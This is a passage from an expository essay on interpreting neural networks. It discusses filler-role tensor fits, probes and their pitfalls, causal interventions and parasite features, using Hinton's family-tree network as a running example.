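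Echoes could also make a model harder to control. A probe that detects toxic text from the last word of a prompt might learn the direction Av if that word is harmless but follows a toxic one. If the model's next word depends mainly on v, removing Av would do little, even though the probe was accurate. Wattenberg and Viégas present this case as hypothetical.

An autoencoder trained on Hinton's role codes would learn much the same features, one for English people in questions and another for English people in answers. The two schemes differ in whether a single matrix converts every person's question code into their answer code. If it does, a researcher who has worked out the matrix from 20 people can use it to predict the answer code of the twenty-first.

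### Fitting fillers and roles to trained networks

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, looked for this kind of structure in networks that nobody had designed to have it. They approximated a network's activation vectors with

W(Σ_i f_i ⊗ r_i) + b,

where f_i ⊗ r_i is the tensor product of a filler and its role, and W and b reshape the grid into a vector of the right length. The researchers choose which fillers and roles each input contains, and training finds the vectors, W and b. They then put the approximation into the network in place of its own vectors and check whether it still gives the right answer.

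They started with small networks that reverse lists of letters. When each letter's role was its position counted from both ends, the approximation worked on at least 99.98 percent of test lists in all ten networks. Giving every letter the same role, which discards the order, worked very poorly. A scheme that defined each role by the two neighbouring letters also did worse, although it had 729 roles instead of 21, so having many adjustable vectors isn't enough for a good fit. They also trained networks to sort letters alphabetically, a task in which the original order doesn't matter. For those networks, discarding the order worked well.

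McCoy and colleagues examined seven language models, using the vector at the full stop after a sentence. They trained a separate network to reconstruct the sentence from that vector, then replaced the vector with its role-based approximation. The network still reconstructed all the simple sentences perfectly, such as "The spy helped the poet". For more varied sentences, roles based on word order worked much better than roles based on grammar, which suggests that the vector mainly stores the order of the words. These tests show what information the vector holds and in what form, but not whether the language model reads it in the same way, because a separate network reconstructed the sentences.

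To deal with that, the researchers ran a larger test on GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI. It covered arithmetic, syllogisms, short Python programs and three ways of rewriting an English sentence. They replaced the model's vectors for the input at every layer and let the model produce its own answer. The roles that worked best were specific to the task, such as "adjective describing the object", and each token's vector had to include the earlier tokens as well as the token itself. With these roles, average accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the model's normal accuracy on all six tasks.

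The result depends heavily on the role labels. One of the roles for the Python task was "second letter in the list that is the value of x", and a program written by the researchers had to analyse the code to assign that label. The result shows that GPT-OSS's vectors contain the outcome of such an analysis, but it doesn't show how the model arrives at it. McCoy and colleagues say they aren't claiming that networks compute tensor products.

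### Moving a word to another role

A code of this kind lets researchers change a single role and leave everything else alone. For the sentence "The economists stopped the polite tourists", McCoy and colleagues subtracted the fitted vector for "polite" as an adjective of the object and added the one for "polite" as an adjective of the subject. GPT-OSS then usually answered as if it had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists". The table shows how often some of these edits worked.

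| Edit to GPT-OSS | Success (percent) |
|---|---|
| Swap two numbers in a sum | 97.8 |
| Move a letter from one Python list to another | 95.0 |
| Change which function the program calls | 95 |
| Move an adjective from object to subject | 98.0 |
| Move a relative clause from object to subject | 95.8 |
| Move a prepositional phrase from object to subject | 89.2 |

The average across all 31 kinds of edit was 90.3 percent. The relative clauses are an especially good test because the model had to put the sentence into the present tense. When "who recommended the astronauts" moves from a singular noun to a plural one, "recommends" has to become "recommend". GPT-OSS usually got this right, so it wasn't just copying the words in a new order.

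The researchers also tried editing only the vectors at the changed word. This worked nearly as well as the full edit when they replaced one word with another, but much less well when they changed a word's role. GPT-OSS seems to store a word's identity mostly in that word's own vectors, but to spread information about its role across the vectors of later words. A researcher who looked at one token at a time could easily identify the words but miss how they relate.

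### Pairs that the fit has never seen

A good fit doesn't rule out Fodor and Pylyshyn's worst case, in which "spy as subject" and "spy as object" are unrelated, because the approximation might learn a separate vector for each pair. McCoy and colleagues therefore left some pairs out when they fitted it. For example, they removed every list with C in third place, then tested the fit on lists with C in that position.

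If the network stored each pair separately, the fit could at best place the familiar letters and guess where the others go. With n unfamiliar pairs, such a guess would be right once in n! times, or one time in six for three pairs. The fit did much better for almost all the small networks, for the full stops in all seven language models, and for every GPT-OSS task except arithmetic. It failed, as it should, on artificial models built without a systematic way of combining fillers and roles.

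*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) uses the same idea to explain why several other methods work. Zhang and McCoy fitted fillers and roles to sentences like "the actor will see the chef". The fit explained over 90 percent of the variance in three models designed to produce sentence vectors, and over 60 percent in three ordinary language models. From each fit, they calculated a probe for the subject by undoing W, unbinding the subject role and comparing the result with the known fillers. The calculated probes were about as accurate as trained probes. If this explanation is right, probes for subjects and objects detect the same filler vectors and differ only in the role they unbind.

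They also built sparse autoencoders from the fits, with one latent for each pair, such as "actor as subject". The latents matched the intended pairs well, though the autoencoders reconstructed the activity slightly less accurately than the best trained ones. A standard autoencoder would have separate features for "actor as subject" and "actor as object", and only the fit shows that they share a filler. Every sentence had the same template, with the subject as the second word, so we can't tell from these experiments whether the role is "subject" or just "second word".

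### What still needs explaining

Fodor and Pylyshyn wrote in 1988 that nobody had shown how to get the effect of structured symbols in a network without building a symbol system. The 2026 results provide much of that demonstration. Ordinary training produces codes in which the same filler can combine with different roles. Changing a role also changes the model's answer in the expected way, which matters because Fodor and Pylyshyn required the structure of a representation to affect what the system does.

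It is harder to say whether these networks merely implement a symbol system. McCoy and colleagues think they don't, and prefer Smolensky's 1988 view that networks come close to a symbol system without fully becoming one. One reason they give is that the edits to GPT-OSS fail about a tenth of the time. But an edit can also fail because the fitted vectors are slightly wrong, which would not be evidence about the model. Their better evidence comes from the full stops. For complex sentences in GPT-OSS's middle layer, the network that reconstructs sentences was right 71 percent of the time with the model's own vectors and 96 percent with the approximations, even though it was trained only on the model's own. The approximations apparently keep the structure and remove something that interferes with reconstruction, which could be noise or information that GPT-OSS needs for other purposes.

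The remaining part of Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 argument is about explanation. They accepted that someone could build a network that handles both "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John", but they wanted to know what guarantees that every mind that can handle one can handle the other. McCoy and colleagues' test on unfamiliar pairs doesn't address this, because they withheld the pairs only from the approximation. The language models had trained on ordinary text, where words such as "spy" appear in many roles.

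When researchers withhold combinations from the network itself, the results are often worse. McCoy and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Kim and Linzen, whose networks had seen "hedgehog" only as the subject of a sentence and often made mistakes when it was the object. The reversal curse is a related failure of inference in language models. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may form a systematic code only for combinations it has met. They compare this to word2vec, in which the vector for "queen" has a sensible relation to "king" only because "queen" was in the training text.

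*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial explanation. Language models learn from text that people produce, which follows the rules of symbolic systems such as grammar, logic and programming languages. Training a model to predict that text well therefore favors systematic behavior. Training can also reward this skill directly, by giving a network many small tasks that each require combining familiar parts in a new way. Griffiths and colleagues conclude that symbols describe the problem that minds and networks have to solve, while neural networks describe how they approximately solve it. They also note that people aren't perfectly systematic either, and that networks trained on these small tasks can match human mistakes better than a purely symbolic model does.

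This explains why the right training is likely to produce systematic codes. Fodor and Pylyshyn asked why unsystematic ones can't occur, and a network whose systematicity depends on its training data doesn't answer that. But if the systematicity of human minds depends on experience in the same way, there may be no guarantee to explain.

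## Does finding a feature in a network show that the network uses it?

Hinton found a person unit whose activity tracked which generation a person belongs to, but this doesn't show that the network uses generation to work out its answers. The layers above might not use the unit, or they might depend on something else that correlates with generation.

Suppose all eight grandparents in the two family trees wear glasses, as do Arthur and Marco, but nobody else does. The training questions don't mention glasses, so the network can't be using them. Yet a researcher could use the generation unit to guess that only the oldest generation wears glasses, and would be right for 22 of the 24 people. Guessing that nobody wears them would be right for only 14. The unit predicts glasses only because they correlate with generation, which the network may well use.

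For this reason, Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, asks for more than information before calling an internal state a representation. The system must be able to use the information, this use must enable robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state must help cause that behaviour. A map of Toronto carries information about the ink the printer had available, but someone navigating by it uses only what it shows about the streets. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, also require that a representation can be wrong. If the generation unit had the wrong value for Christopher, the network should answer as if he belonged to another generation.

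### Removing units

One way to test whether a network uses a unit is to take it out. Mozer and Smolensky (1988), in *Skeletonization*, developed a method for finding and trimming the units a network needs least. They wanted to improve learning, and also to make networks easier to understand by reducing them to minimal "rules". As Reed and Marks (1999), in *Neural Smithing*, explain, the method defines a unit's relevance as

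ρ = (error without the unit) − (error with the unit).

Calculating this directly takes a separate run through the data for every unit. Mozer and Smolensky avoided that by giving each unit i a gate α_i, so that the total input to a unit j above it becomes

x_j = Σ_i α_i y_i w_ji.

A gate α of 1 leaves the unit unchanged, and a gate of 0 removes it. The rate at which the error changes with the gate, measured at α = 1, gives an estimate of the unit's relevance, and backpropagation computes that rate for every unit at once. But the estimate fails with squared error, because the rate then contains the factor y − d, the gap between output and target. This gap is close to zero in a trained network, so every unit would look irrelevant. Mozer and Smolensky instead measured error by the absolute size of the gap.

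Removing a unit can mislead researchers even when they calculate the effect exactly, because removal sets the unit's activity to zero, and zero may already represent something. Suppose the nationality unit is near 1 for English people and near 0 for Italians. Removing it barely affects the Italian questions but makes Colin, who is English, look Italian, so the network should name Gina and Angela as his aunts. A researcher who only counted errors would see the network get the English questions wrong and the Italian ones right, and might conclude that the unit stores facts about the English family.

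Removing units one at a time can also miss units that matter. Suppose weight decay has split one job between two identical units, each adding 3 to an output unit's total input, while the other inputs add up to −1.5. The total is 4.5. Removing one unit lowers it to 1.5, which still gives the output unit an activity of 0.8. Removing both lowers it to −1.5, and the output switches off. Each unit looks useless when tested alone, although the network needs at least one of them.

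Psychologists damaged networks for a different purpose, to see whether the errors resembled those of people with brain injuries. In 1991, Hinton and Tim Shallice did this with a network that mapped written words to meanings. Damage to almost any part of the network made it confuse words with similar meanings and also words that look alike. This made the network a plausible model of a reading disorder, but it also meant that researchers could infer little about what a part normally did from the kind of error that damaging it caused.

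### Why an accurate probe can mislead

A probe tests for information without damaging anything. To train one for "oldest generation", a researcher records the activation vector h for each person and fits weights w and a constant b so that

p = σ(w · h + b)

is close to 1 for grandparents and close to 0 for everyone else, where σ is the logistic function. The researcher then tests the probe on people left out of the fitting.

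A probe with enough weights can fit any set of labels. There are 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, ways to label 24 people yes or no. If each person is represented by the activities of six units, as in Hinton's network, a linear probe can perfectly fit only about 291,000 of these labellings, or 1.7 percent. If each person is represented by 4,096 numbers, as in GPT-J, it can normally fit all of them, including labels assigned by coin toss. A perfect fit on the people used to train the probe is therefore fairly good evidence of a feature in the small network, but no evidence of one in the large network.

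Testing on held-out examples doesn't always solve this, because ordinary text repeats the same words. A probe for parts of speech can memorize that "dog" is a noun and then get it right in every new sentence. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to measure how much of a probe's accuracy comes from memorizing. They gave each word a random label, the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these labels. The language model can't have learned the labels, so any success comes from the probe itself. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

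In tests on ELMo, a language model from 2018, probes were slightly more accurate at reading parts of speech from the first layer than from the second, but much more selective on the second. A researcher who compared only accuracy could have picked the wrong layer.

Control tasks detect when a probe memorizes its labels, but they wouldn't detect the problem with the glasses probe. That probe can predict glasses accurately from information about generation, and it would still fail on random labels, so it would count as selective.

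In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues tested use more directly with a method they called amnesic probing, which removes the information and checks whether the model's behaviour changes. If w is a probe's direction, scaled to length 1, then

h′ = h − (w · h)w

removes everything the probe could read along that direction. In the earlier rotated code for four people, generation lies along (0.71, 0.71). Christopher's code is (0, 1.41) and Victoria's is (−1.41, 0), and removing that direction turns both into (−0.71, 0.71). Those two people differed only in generation, so now nothing distinguishes them. In a real model, other directions may carry the same property, so the researchers trained a new probe after each removal and repeated the process until linear probes could find nothing more.

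"Amnesic Probing" removed the directions that encode a property from the internal representations of BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, and compared the effect with that of removing the same number of random directions. How accurately a probe could read a property did not predict how much BERT's word predictions worsened when the property was removed.

Removing a feature and checking whether the network's answers change gives much better evidence of use than measuring how accurately the feature can be decoded. But the removal also takes out whatever correlates with that feature. In Hinton's network, the direction that best predicts who wears glasses is largely the direction for generation. Removing it would disrupt answers about Christopher, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the network uses information about glasses.

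### How much do word associations explain?

A probe may also succeed because the information was already there before the network processed it. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested this on four published findings about language models by replacing each model's activation vectors with static word vectors from word2vec and two similar methods, GloVe and fastText. A word's static vector summarizes which words it tends to appear with, and is the same in every sentence. The paper represented names, sentences and stories as averages of their words' vectors, which ignore word order.

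In the results table, R² is the share of the variation that the predictions explain. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| What the probe reads | Measure | Static word vectors | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of places | R² | 0.50–0.59 | 0.88–0.91 |
| Year a historical figure died | R² | 0.42–0.57 | 0.79–0.84 |
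| Pain, against matched control sentences | AUC | 0.85–0.88 | 0.91–1.00 |
| Twelve emotions in stories | AUC | 0.84–0.88 | no comparable score |

Averaged word vectors contain some geographic information. Barenholtz looked for the words whose vectors were most similar to those of eastern or western places. Eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and western ones to the names of American universities and cities. Many such words together allow a rough guess at a place's longitude, although no single word is enough.

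In the emotion test, banning the obvious words helped little. The original researchers had told the writer of their stories never to use the emotion's name or a direct synonym. Those stories weren't public, so Barenholtz used others written under the same instructions. Static vectors still identified the emotion, because stories about grief, for example, share much of their vocabulary.

The language models still did better in some ways. Static vectors could barely separate pain from intense positive experiences (an AUC of 0.66 to 0.71), while all 25 language models in the original pain research could. On places and dates, the models' lead shrank when Barenholtz used vectors for whole Wikipedia articles, so that two towns with the same name no longer shared a vector. These article vectors reached an R² of 0.79 for coordinates, about the same as Pythia-2.8B, and 0.80 for year of death, close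 to the 0.82 of Llama-2-7B. But they matched Pythia only on R², which a few very large errors can lower. Pythia's median error was 1,192 kilometres, compared with 2,448 for the article vectors and 758 for Llama-2.

Barenholtz argues that the models are mainly better at sorting places into the right country and people into the right century, which richer word associations would also achieve. A place's country alone is enough for an R² of about 0.96. Within countries, the correlation between predicted and true latitudes was only 0.35 for Llama-2, though well above GloVe's 0.06.

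One of Barenholtz's checks suggests that Llama-2 contains more detail than this. A probe trained on all places gains most by getting the countries right, so it may neglect smaller differences. When Barenholtz removed the country information from Llama-2's activations and trained a new probe on the rest, the correlation within countries rose to 0.55. Also removing what static vectors could predict lowered it only to 0.46, so Llama-2 holds some finer geography that these vectors don't supply. But none of the representations worked as a world map. When Barenholtz left a whole continent out of the training data, the probes for every representation predicted its coordinates worse than a constant guess would have.

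The baseline shows where information could have come from, not whether the model uses it. A model might rely heavily on a simple word association, or contain a detailed map that it never uses. Barenholtz leaves the question of use to experiments in which researchers change the model's activity and observe its behaviour.

### Features that take up more room than others

Probes and similarity measures can also misrepresent how important a feature is. Andrew Lampinen, Stephanie Chan and Katherine Hermann showed this in 2024 by training networks to compute several features of each input at once. Some were simple, such as copying one part of the input, and others harder, such as checking whether two parts differed. The networks learned all the features equally well, and each mattered equally to the output. But the simple features, and those the networks learned first, usually accounted for much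 more of the variation in the hidden activity.

The four-person code with a tripled generation unit shows how this can happen. The next layer compensates by giving that unit a smaller weight, so generation and branch still affect the output equally. But generation is now +3 or −3 while branch is +1 or −1, so generation accounts for 9/(9 + 1), or 90 percent, of the variance. Principal component analysis would rank generation far above branch, and a researcher who kept only the largest components might discard branch.

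### Swapping a feature's value

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) uses a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet to explain three separate checks. The feature was sensitive, because it became active for descriptions of the bridge in many languages and for pictures of it. It was specific, because nothing else activated it as strongly. The third check was an intervention, which changes a network's activity and tests whether the output changes as expected. When researchers amplified the feature, the model brought up the bridge in answer to unrelated questions, including one about the highest-calorie food at McDonald's.

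Amplifying a feature shows what it can do to the output, but it may push activity far outside the normal range. A swap stays closer to normal, because it takes a value from one input and uses it in another. Suppose the hypothesis is that Hinton's network finds a person's nationality, branch and generation, then combines them with the relation to choose an answer. One can test the part about generation in four steps:

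1. Ask the network for Victoria's son and record the activity that is supposed to represent her generation.
2. Ask for Christopher's son, but replace his generation activity with Victoria's.
3. Make the same replacement in the hypothesis. An English person in Christopher's branch, but one generation younger, would have Colin as a son.
4. Check whether the network's answer has changed from Arthur to Colin.

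Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps on which the network and the hypothesis agree. If they agree on every swap, the hypothesis is a causal abstraction of the network, a simpler description that still predicts the network's output when someone changes the intermediate steps. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents this framework as a way to avoid "just-so" stories about what networks do.

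To make a swap, a researcher has to know where the feature is. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) describes distributed alignment search, which looks for a small set of directions such that swapping the activity along them produces the outputs the hypothesis predicts. Geiger and colleagues needed this kind of search for a network that saw two pairs of objects and had to decide whether the objects matched in both pairs or differed in both. They couldn't match the obvious two-step solution to any groups of individual units, but they could once they rotated the hidden layer.

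### Matching any algorithm to any network

A rotation is a fairly simple map from the network's activity to the variables of the hypothesis, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be simple. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if any reversible map is allowed, essentially any algorithm for a task can be matched to any network that solves it, so a match is not evidence that the network uses that algorithm. The proof assumes, among other conditions, that the network never gives two different inputs the same hidden activity. The input can then be identified from the activity, and a sufficiently flexible map can use this to move the activity wherever it has to be to produce the desired answer.

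Sutter and colleagues also showed that such maps can be learned in practice. In one task, a model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and has to predict "Juana". They tested the hypothesis that the model tracks the order of the names. With a flexible nonlinear map, the results matched this hypothesis on 100 percent of the swaps in Pythia models with random weights. Those models can't do the task at all, so the match must have come from the map itself.

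Two further results suggest how to tell whether a match is meaningful. With linear maps, the scores roughly followed the model's progress in training, and came close to perfect only when the model had learned the task. When Sutter and colleagues tested a nonlinear map on names that weren't in its training data, it failed. They point out that researchers had the same argument about probes and never agreed on how complex a probe should be, because a more complex probe could find more but also memorize more.

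Geiger and colleagues accept the proof. They compare it to a problem in philosophy, raised by Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992, that loose definitions of computation let almost any physical object count as running any program. In their view, a network that matches an algorithm only through a very complicated map still implements it in a minimal sense, since one could use the map to control the network. But the algorithm is a poor explanation of the network, because people want explanations that predict what a system will do next. A child who has really learned to compare pairs of shapes and faces should also be able to compare pairs of arrows. Likewise, an algorithm that describes how a network works should predict its answers to inputs that weren't used to find the match.

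This reply makes the test harder to pass, and the failure on new names shows that the harder test can catch bad matches. But the reply leaves open how different the new inputs have to be. A researcher who tested only new sentences with the old names would have missed the problem.

### Joining two unrelated directions

Even a linear map can find a feature that the network doesn't use. Suppose Hinton's network had a unit for sex with no outgoing connections, so that it couldn't affect any answer, and a unit for nationality that made the answer English when its activity was above zero and Italian when it was below. Colin's activities on the two units are (1, 0.5) and Charlotte's are (−1, 0.5). Both are English and they have the same aunts.

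Swapping only the sex unit between Colin and Charlotte doesn't change the answer, because the rest of the network doesn't use it. Swapping only the nationality unit doesn't change the answer either, because both people have the same value. But suppose a researcher replaces Colin's sum of the two units, 1.5, with Charlotte's, −0.5, and keeps his difference at 0.5. His units become (0, −0.5), and the network now names Italian aunts. This makes it look as if a person's sex determines the nationality of the answer, although the network contains no such rule.

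In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found this effect in real language models. They call the result a parasite feature because it joins a direction that only separates the inputs to another that steers the output. They deliberately searched Pythia-1B for a nonsensical rule, that male subjects take singular verbs and female subjects take plural ones, as in "the woman are". The model doesn't follow this rule, but they still found a direction along which swapping the subject's gender changed the verb's number. Their map was a rotation followed by a free linear transformation of only two coordinates.

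A second case was harder to recognize as a mistake. Adding 27 and 64 requires carrying a 1 from the ones column to the tens. If a model stores that 1 somewhere, replacing it with the 0 from a sum without a carry should change the answer from 91 to 81. Sutter and colleagues found two directions in Llama-3.1-8B where the replacement had this effect. But when they removed both directions, the model's accuracy on such sums only fell from 99.1 to 98.8 percent. The model could apparently add without them, though this isn't conclusive because models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

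Plotting the activity also helped separate real features from parasites. For the ordinary rule that plural subjects take plural verbs, the inputs already lay in the region that produced the matching output. For the parasites, the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the direction that changed the output.

Makelov and colleagues had earlier raised a similar worry, arguing that swaps can work by activating pathways that are normally dormant. Wu and colleagues replied that involving a dormant pathway doesn't by itself make an explanation false, because a feature may legitimately lie partly along directions that later layers ignore. The carry example is stronger evidence, because the removal test indicates that the model can add without the supposed feature.

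### Several explanations that all pass

Even a real match may not be the only one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to check every possibility. One network, with two hidden layers of three units each, computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. This function can be built from simpler steps in several ways, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A".

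Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits, parts of the network that still give every right answer without the rest. They found 85, which could be interpreted as logical steps in an average of about 536 consistent ways each. They then started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that matched them under swaps. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. Larger networks had more explanations, and fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one perfect match.

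Many of these explanations may differ only in small ways, such as whether a circuit includes one extra unit. The task also has only four combinations of inputs, so few swaps could tell two algorithms apart. When the researchers trained networks to compute several functions at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four functions. That gives some hope that models that do many things have fewer explanations, but Méloux and colleagues are right that someone would have to demonstrate this.

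If the goal is to predict or control a network, two explanations that do this equally well may both be acceptable. The choice between them matters more if someone wants to know which steps the network actually takes. On this point, *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that two models can agree under every matching intervention without that agreement determining where in the network each variable is.

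### Testing the 1986 generation unit

All these tests could be run on the person unit that Hinton labelled as generation. A probe would almost certainly succeed, since he could see the pattern by eye. In a control task with randomly assigned generations, a probe on the six units would usually fail, so the first probe's success would also be selective. Neither result would show that the layers above use the unit.

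Comparing the unit with static vectors would be pointless, because a person's six activities are already a static vector, the same in every question. The comparison would make more sense in the central layer, where the network has to combine the person with the relation. There one could test whether a probe for the answer's generation does better on the layer's activities than on the person and relation codes placed side by side.

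Removing the unit would give everyone the lowest level of activity, which stands for either the oldest or the youngest generation. The network would still answer questions about that generation correctly, but it would probably get many others wrong. Those errors would be evidence that the network uses the unit, but they would make it look as if the unit mattered only for some people. Setting the activity to its middle value would instead represent everyone as a member of the middle generation, so the network should name Colin as Christopher's son.

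A swap tests the same prediction with a value the network itself produces. If giving the unit its value for Victoria changed the answer to "Christopher's son" from Arthur to Colin, that would be good evidence that the network uses the unit as a code for generation. If the answer stayed the same, the layers above might not use the unit, or another unit might also encode generation. Swapping all six units wouldn't show whether the network uses this one for generation, because it would turn the question into one about Victoria and always produce Colin.

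The unit might carry only part of the feature, so a researcher could search for the best direction across all six units. With only 24 people, the search could easily find a direction that fits the data by chance. To guard against this, the researcher could find the direction using only the English family and then test it on the Italian family, where the same swap should produce Alfonso.

Even a perfect score on swaps among Christopher, Victoria and Colin would fit at least two descriptions of the unit. It could hold generation, as one variable with three values, or the answers to two yes-or-no questions, whether the person has parents in the tree and whether the person has children there. Either would separate these three people. But the two questions would group Arthur and Jennifer with Colin, because they have parents and no children in the tree, and would put Margaret and Charles, who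 have neither, in a fourth group. The unit's values for these four people would show which description fits better.

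## Does explaining a small network explain a large one?

A researcher could run all of these tests on the 1986 network in a day or so. Whether the results would apply to ChatGPT depends on how alike the two kinds of network are, and Hinton thinks they are very alike. In his Romanes Lecture at Oxford in February 2024, he called the family-tree network a tiny language model and described today's large models as its descendants. In his account, both turn words into features and use the interactions between those features to predict the next word, without storing sentences to repeat. He argued that a large model's understanding consists of these features and their interactions, and that people understand language in much the same way.

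### What the two kinds of network share

| | Family-tree network | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Code for an input item | six learned numbers per person | thousands of learned numbers per token |
| Task | name the missing third term | predict the next token |
| Learning procedure | backpropagation | backpropagation |
| Context | one person and one relation | all the earlier text |
| How inputs combine | through fixed connections | through attention, which depends on the text |
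| Size | 576 weights | billions or trillions of weights |
| Training data | 100 questions about two invented families | text that people wrote for other purposes |

Learned codes and the prediction of a missing term carry over well from Hinton's network to language models, but the network has no counterpart to attention, the step in which a language model calculates how much each earlier token should contribute to the current one. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) give the example of a model that continues "ABABA" with "B". Some attention heads find an earlier A, and others pick up the token that came after it. The model can do this without having learned anything about A and B in training. Hinton's network has no earlier text to search, so all its information about Colin has to be in its weights, and even a perfect explanation of it would include nothing like this mechanism.

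The data differ just as much. Every regularity in Hinton's family trees is exact, and the name "Colin" always refers to the same person. Ordinary text contains mistakes and jokes, and the same name can refer to thousands of different people.

Hinton's comparison therefore shows that the two networks are built and trained in the same basic way, which doesn't guarantee that they learn the same things. In Saxe and colleagues' simulations, even networks with the same design and task developed different internal representations if they started from large weights. There is some direct evidence that small networks and language models arrange the people in a family tree similarly, but it doesn't cover how they work out an answer. Researchers would have to know how a large model works to tell whether it understands in the same way as the small one.

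### A working network is not yet a theory

In *Networks and Theories* (1991), the psychologist Michael McCloskey asked what psychologists learn from a network that reproduces human behaviour, a question that applies to networks of any size. His main example was a network by Mark Seidenberg and James McClelland that learned to read English words aloud and matched many findings about human readers. McCloskey denied that it was a theory of reading. Its designers could describe the layers, the input code and the training procedure, but not what the network had learned about particular words or how it used that knowledge to pronounce them. They also couldn't say which details of the design were essential.

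Someone could enter "Colin" and "aunt" into Hinton's trained network, get Margaret and Jennifer, and still have no idea how the network, or a person, works out who Colin's aunts are. Printing out the network's 576 weights would not help much.

*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) makes a similar point using the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis. The first level describes what a system computes, such as a person's relatives. The second describes its representations and the algorithm it applies to them, and the third describes how hardware or software carries this out. Without some interpretation, a second-level description of a trained network is trivial, because it can only list the network's vectors as the representations and its whole calculation as the algorithm. Hinton's labels for generation and nationality were an early attempt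 at a better description.

McCloskey still thought networks could be useful to psychologists in the way that animal models are useful in medicine. Researchers can do experiments on mice that they can't do on people, and the results may suggest a theory of human memory, even though a mouse is not itself a theory. Networks are even easier to experiment on, because a researcher can change any unit, undo the change and try again.

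A finding about the family-tree network is a hypothesis about language models until someone tests it on one, just as a drug that works in mice still has to go through trials in people. Kim and colleagues' bilinear relations have the same status, because they come from models trained only on invented families. Anyone with access to a language model's weights can also experiment on it directly, which reduces the need for a stand-in. Small networks are therefore most useful for checking whether a method works, since testing it on them takes little compute.

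Even a complete account of a network might not satisfy a scientist. Hinton remarked in 1986 that scientists would not accept a theory made of very many statistical laws, yet that may be the most accurate description of what a network learns. His own network draws its conclusions from many micro-inferences, each of which makes some answers more likely and others less. For two small families, a person could read the whole list. For a language model, the list might run to millions, and someone who had it would understand little more than someone who couldn't see inside the model. They could look up any single law, but they would need a computer to work out what all the laws together imply about Colin's aunts. A full explanation would therefore have to identify every part and organize the parts into something short enough for a person to follow.

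### What an invented family hides

Hinton knew to look for generation and nationality because he had drawn the trees himself. Knowing which features are there makes it much easier to test a method. Korznikov and colleagues, for example, could tell that some autoencoders had missed nearly all the features in artificial data only because they had made the features themselves. Nobody has a full list of the features in a language model, so the same autoencoders might have seemed to work there.

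The drawback is that researchers tend to check for what they put in. For instance, someone who looked only for the obvious match between the two families in Lampinen and colleagues' networks would have missed the mirror image.

In a small enough domain, researchers can get around the problem by checking every possibility. A laptop could compare a unit's activity with every possible division of Hinton's 24 people into two groups. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of such divisions has about 15,000 digits, even ignoring context. Researchers therefore have to choose what to look for in a language model, and since a large model has millions of units, they also have to choose where to look. Davies and Khakzar write that there is no generally accepted way to decide which units to study.

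Generation is also easier to isolate in Hinton's invented family trees, where it depends only on who is related to whom. In a language model, it is mixed up with dates of birth, old-fashioned first names and words like "retired". Finding generation in the trees therefore doesn't test whether a method can separate it from these.

### The old kinship data as a new benchmark

*Neural Structural Reasoner* (Jia, Pan and Ji, 2026) reuses the kinship data to test reasoning. Its network has a unit for each person, each relation, and each pairing of a person with a relation. Anyone can follow the network's reasoning by watching which units become active, because the designers assigned each unit its meaning. In Hinton's network, the hidden units acquired their meanings through training.

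The new network learns which chains of relations imply other relations. It gives each possible rule the weight

w = (cases of the chain in which the other relation also holds) / (all cases of the chain).

In Hinton's trees, a mother's brother is always an uncle, so that rule has a weight of 1. A nephew's father is a brother in only one case out of four. Colin's father, James, is Jennifer's brother, but not the brother of Arthur, Margaret or Charles.

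Jia and colleagues thought the original data was too small, and too easy because a system could fill in missing facts just by reversing known ones. (Reversing isn't quite enough, since the reverse of "nephew" can be "aunt" or "uncle".) So they added "sibling" and five relations defined as chains, such as "grandmother" and "cousin", and drew most of the test questions from the new relations.

This kind of data is good for finding out what a part of a network does. When Jia and colleagues switched off the units that handle chains, the network's score fell from 0.95 to 0.46. The score averages 1 divided by the rank of the right answer, so a network that always ranked the right answer second would score 0.5. On a dataset about countries, where most questions take a single step, the same change lowered the score by only 0.03. The researchers could predict this difference because they knew which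 questions required a chain.

Comparisons between methods are harder to interpret. The table shows how often five methods ranked the right person first on the extended kinship data.

| Method | Right person first (percent) |
|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues' network | 94.3 |
| DistMult | 90.6 |
| ConvE | 74.9 |
| TransE | 2.2 |
| RESCAL | 0.2 |

RESCAL, the bilinear scheme, did no better than picking one of the 480 people at random. Yet DistMult is RESCAL with the off-diagonal entries of each relation's matrix set to zero, so RESCAL can represent anything that DistMult can. RESCAL's score must therefore reflect a failure of training, not a limit on what a bilinear relation can express.

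DistMult's success is misleading too. Its score for a pair of people is

Σ_i a_i r_i b_i,

which stays the same if a and b change places. It therefore can't distinguish "Colin's grandmother is Penelope" from "Penelope's grandmother is Colin". In families with three generations, this hardly matters. The only people with grandparents in the tree are the youngest, and they aren't anyone's grandparents, so the reversed facts never suggest a wrong answer. A fourth generation would expose the weakness.

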